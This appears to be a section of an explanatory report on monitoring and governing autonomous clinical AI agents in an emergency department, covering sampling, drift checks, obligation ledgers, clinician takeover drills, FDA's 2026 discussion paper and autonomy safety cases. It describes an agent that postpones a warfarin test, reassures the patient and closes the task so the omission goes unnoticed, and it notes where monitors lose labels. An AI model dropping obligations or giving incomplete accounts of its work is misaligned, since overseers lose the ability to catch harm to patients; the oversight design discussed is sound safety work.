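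### The monitoring loop

Monitoring starts with a random sample of cases that the system did not flag. Suppose the system handles 2,000 cases a month without prior approval and flags 100 of them for a clinician. If the clinician also reviews a random 190 of the other 1,900 and finds one harmful error, the best estimate is ten harmful errors among the unflagged cases that month, with a 95% confidence interval from one to about 55. After a year at the same rate, with 12 errors in 2,280 sampled cases, the interval narrows to between 5 and 17 a month.

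Sampled cases can be combined over a year only if the system stays the same all year. If the developer updates each of the three agents every three months, in different months, the system changes every month and no version accumulates more than 190 sampled cases. Releasing the updates together would give each version three months of data.

The hospital should also track outcomes such as emergency surgery, return visits and deaths within 30 days. But by the time it has these outcomes for the first day's patients, the system will have handled another 2,000 patients.

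Drift detection is faster. Drift is a gradual change in performance, or in the cases that the system receives. One way to look for it is to rerun a fixed set of test cases every night, which Innolitics proposed to US regulators in 2024 as a way to notice a supplier's unannounced model change. With 300 cases and 95% accuracy, chance alone can move the nightly score by up to about 2.5 points in either direction, so a small decline takes several nights to show. The fixed cases also can't reveal a change in the patients. Comparing them with the sample of live cases helps to locate a problem:

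| Fixed test cases | Live cases | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worse | Worse | The software changed |
| Unchanged | Worse | The patients, the records or the way staff use the system changed |
| Worse | Unchanged | The software changed in a way that hasn't yet affected many current patients |

Some warning signs can be measured without a clinician, such as the share of patients with no medication list or the number of CT scans per 100 patients with abdominal pain. These measures are easy to collect but ambiguous. If scans fall from 30 to 20 per 100, the system may have become better at choosing which patients to scan, or it may be missing clots.

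A reviewer who checks actions one at a time can also miss a failure that builds up over several of them. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, who is travelling when a test is due. The agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, tells him his last result was fine, and closes the completed task. Each step may be defensible, but closing the task can delete the only reminder, and then nobody notices the test never happened.

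The proposed remedy is an obligation ledger, which lists every outstanding task with its deadline and the person responsible. A task stays open until someone verifies that it is done or cancels it and records a clinical reason. The number of tasks that are overdue or have no person responsible is a useful monthly measure because it picks up omissions, which leave no action for a reviewer to sample.

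When a patient is harmed, the hospital needs to trace the error through the log and then find other patients who may have been affected. Suppose the man returns with a dead section of bowel after the system sent him home, and the log shows that the information-gathering agent recorded him as taking a blood thinner he had said he'd stopped. If the fault began with a prompt that went live on 3 March, the hospital can search for every patient since then whose interview and notes disagree about a drug, and phone them. It can do this only if the log records which model, prompt and tools each agent was using.

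### Restoring review

*From model failure to system harm* proposes that each monitoring indicator should have a responsible person, a review schedule, a limit and a planned response. An unexplained shift in the data, for example, could lead the hospital to hold deployment, investigate and revalidate. Liu and Liu add that a persistent pattern of harm should be enough to narrow or suspend the system's authority before anyone proves the cause, which could take months.

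The hospital can restrict the software's autonomy without removing all of it. In their viewpoint on the clinical autonomy gradient, Liu and Liu list three responses for when the conditions for delegation fail: withholding, downgrading and suspending actions. In the emergency department, the software could withhold one scan order because two records conflict on the patient's identity. It could downgrade all scan orders to A2, so that a doctor has to release each one. Or it could suspend scan orders.

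Restoring review also requires a clinician who can take over. Liu and Liu propose interrupting the agent both at random and when little time remains to correct its course, then measuring how long a clinician takes to assume control. The takeover counts as complete only when the clinician has reconstructed what the agent did and accepted responsibility for the remaining work; acknowledging an alert isn't enough. A hospital that has never run this test can't be sure that its plan for restoring review would work on a weekend night.

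### Removing the reviewer removes the labels

Monitoring depends on labels, meaning judgements about what the right answer was. At A2, the hospital gets these from routine review, in which a doctor accepts or changes each of the 2,000 orders. The labels cover every patient, but they are poor because the doctor may approve orders without reading them. The hospital stops getting these labels when the system begins to act alone.

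The remaining labels come from an unusual group, the cases that the system escalates to doctors, perhaps 200 a month. Suppose the system's provisional diagnosis is right in 80% of those cases and in 97% of the other 1,800. If an update lowers the 97% to 93%, wrong diagnoses among patients whom no doctor sees rise from 54 to 126 a month, but accuracy on the escalated cases could stay at 80%.

The patient's record can also mislead. If the diagnosing agent writes "gastroenteritis" and nobody examines the man again, that remains his final diagnosis. A program that compares the agent's answers with the record will count the diagnosis as correct, and a developer who trains the next model on such records will teach it the same mistake. Each diagnosis in the record should therefore show whether a person or an agent made it, and the agent's own entries should never serve as the standard for a correct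 diagnosis.

The hospital has to replace the lost labels deliberately, and that can take a lot of doctors' time. In this invented example, if approving an order took two minutes, the 2,000 approvals took about 67 hours a month. Carefully reviewing the 190 sampled cases and the 100 flagged cases, at 15 minutes each, takes 72.5 hours, which is more than the approvals took. Patients might still benefit because they no longer wait for a signature, but a hospital that expects to save staff time should do this calculation before it withdraws review.

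Another source of labels is a group of patients who stay under human management. Liu and Liu recommend such a group, where feasible, for the early deployment of high-risk agents. They point out that comparing a system with its own past can't reveal a defect that has been there since launch. The group also helps some doctors maintain their skills. Ideally, the hospital would assign patients to it at random.

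### What FDA proposed in August 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. FDA says the paper doesn't propose any policy change, and the agency leaves open whether its existing legal powers cover the ideas discussed.

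FDA would judge the risk of a software function on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, ranging from giving general information, to giving information that directs someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Innolitics reports that autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. In the emergency department, a system that ordered a repeat blood test on its own would rank high on independence but low on severity, while one that decided on its own to send the man home would rank high on both.

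The third step of the first axis is too vague for evaluating reduced oversight, because "supervision" could mean that a doctor approves each order or only that she can interrupt the system. A grid that put both arrangements in one step would hide the delegation boundary on Liu and Liu's scale.

FDA is considering a prelaunch evaluation process loosely based on how doctors qualify. The first part is benchmarking, which, according to Innolitics, would test "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", instead of the underlying model alone. This is sensible, because Bedi and colleagues' experiment with the best agent for each role showed how misleading the scores of separate parts can be.

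Innolitics lists ten elements for benchmarking: three on safety, four on clinical proficiency, two on how well performance generalizes, and one on agents. The element on agents covers planning within safe limits, recognizing tool errors, and stopping for a human before irreversible actions. None of the ten specifically covers what agents pass to one another, so a developer could apparently address the whole list without measuring how many facts are lost in a handoff.

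The second part, clinical confirmation, can take five forms: tests on past patients' data, shadow mode, trained actors who play patients, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and prospective studies. The FDA doesn't expect every device to need a prospective study. But for a system that acts alone in emergencies, the first four forms seem insufficient, because none of them shows what happens to patients when the system's orders take effect.

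Monitoring after launch would be proportionate to risk. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes repeated benchmarking, periodic review of samples by clinicians, and checks for drift. FDA also asks who should do this work, which hospitals and professional societies could share with manufacturers. Supervisory agents might be able to do part of the monitoring. Their labels would be cheap, but they may make the same errors as the clinical agents.

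When a manufacturer changes a device, it may only need to note the change in its own quality records, or it may need FDA's authorization in advance. A predetermined change control plan is an option between these two, in which the manufacturer describes certain future changes and FDA agrees to them beforehand. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists prompts, guardrails and orchestration logic among the parts that can change. A new routing rule would therefore be a change to the device even if every agent stayed the same.

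With agents, the FDA asks separately, without proposing an answer, whether autonomous action over several steps, the use of outside tools and fewer opportunities for human review call for extra evaluation or oversight.

### Should monitoring replace evidence from before launch?

The most important question is whether FDA should accept more uncertainty at launch in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly that it should, because a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, can bankrupt a small company, and can't predict every failure, whereas monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the answer and has promoted the idea since 2024, but its point about single versions is correct, because a test result may no longer hold once the product changes.

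Accepting less evidence before launch in exchange for monitoring afterwards is reasonable for a tool whose every output a radiologist reads before it affects a patient, because the radiologist limits the harm from early mistakes and provides labels. It is much harder to justify for systems that act alone. Monitoring then finds errors after they have reached patients, with far fewer labels and, for rare injuries, only after thousands of cases. The more authority a system has, the more evidence it should need before launch, even if monitoring afterwards is excellent.

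The comment period closed on 19 October 2026 with more than 500 submissions, whose advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but wants FDA to refine them and exclude software that isn't legally a device. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment. It also wants clinician oversight to be central to the rules' design.

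Lawyers have been more critical of what FDA's paper leaves out. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA doesn't specify how much evidence it would expect in each region of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device, so a developer can place its product on the grid and still not know whether it needs a trial. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the approach would almost certainly require changes in the law.

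Covington thinks formal guidance could take months or years. Until then, the existing device rules apply, and products have reached the market under them. In December 2025, FDA cleared one from Updoc, which also takes part in the ADVOCATE programme. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface that runs a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision. Its clearance does not set a precedent for a system in which three agents decide among themselves whether to send a patient home.

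### Rules in Europe and the UK

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to the risk and the degree of autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias. The Act does not generally require them to approve each case, so an arrangement at A3 might comply if they have a real chance to intervene.

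An amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The UK has no equivalent act. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees medical AI under the rules for medical devices. In 2024 the agency opened AI Airlock, a testing programme in which developers and regulators work together on difficult products. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Testing products before writing rules is slower than writing the rules first, but it may produce better ones if the programme includes systems that act without human approval.

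According to Liu and Liu, the EU AI Act and the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices mainly cover the product's life cycle. Neither addresses whether it is still justified to let the system act for a particular patient, whose condition may have changed since a doctor last checked.

### The autonomy safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined place. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, developers usually write it, and writing it helps expose unstated assumptions. Liu and Liu's viewpoint, published on 24 November 2026, adapts the idea to delegated clinical actions. A "scope of practice" records what the software may do and under which conditions, and an autonomy safety case links that authority to evidence from the deployment and to the remaining risks.

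For the man with abdominal pain, the hospital might write one for a single action. All the details here are invented:

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The system may order an urgent CT angiogram for an adult with severe abdominal pain without a doctor's approval. It may not cancel a scan or send anyone home. |
| Conditions | The patient has no recorded contrast allergy or severe kidney disease. The department has at most 20 patients. A doctor can cancel the order until the scan begins. The software versions are the ones in the tests. |
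| Evidence | The stopped blood thinner reached the diagnosing agent in 297 of 300 simulated cases. In shadow mode, none of 1,000 scan orders was for the wrong patient. In a randomized trial, patients had their scans sooner and unnecessary scans stayed below the preset limit. |
| Remaining risks | The rate of wrong-patient orders could still be 0.3%. Doctors may assume that a patient without an automatic order doesn't need a scan. |
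| Grounds for withdrawal | A wrong-patient scan, a serious reaction to contrast dye despite a recorded allergy, more unnecessary scans than the limit, or any untested change to an agent. |
| Owner and expiry | The head of the emergency department, for six months. |

The claim is deliberately narrow. An unnecessary scan is usually less harmful than a missed clot, so the hospital can let the system order scans without letting it decide that a patient doesn't need one. The evidence wouldn't support letting the system discharge patients. Writing the case also exposes the danger that doctors could become less alert to patients for whom the system hasn't ordered anything, which no test of the software would reveal.

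In their paper on warfarin and similar long-running care, Liu and Liu describe a related "trajectory safety case", which adds a record of the agent's actions and unfinished obligations. Developers would supply the evidence about the model, and the hospital would own the case, because supervision and rescue depend on local staff. If there are more alarms than staff can handle, the hospital should reduce the system's authority or add supervisors rather than silence the alarms. Dividing the work between developer and hospital in this way makes sense, although a small hospital may not have anyone who can judge the developer's evidence.

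Any safety case is open to bias because the people who write it usually want to show that the system is safe. It can be persuasive even when the test behind it included too few patients, and if it is long, people may not read it closely. Someone outside the project should try to refute the safety claim, with access to the raw logs and the power to delay the launch.

Neither of Liu and Liu's proposals has supporting evidence yet. They want independent studies of how much work the method takes and how it affects patient care. A fairly cheap first experiment would give several hospitals the same file of evidence about the same scan order and have each decide independently whether to delegate it, under what conditions and for how long. If half agreed to delegate it and half refused, the safety case would need clearer standards before any regulator could rely on it.
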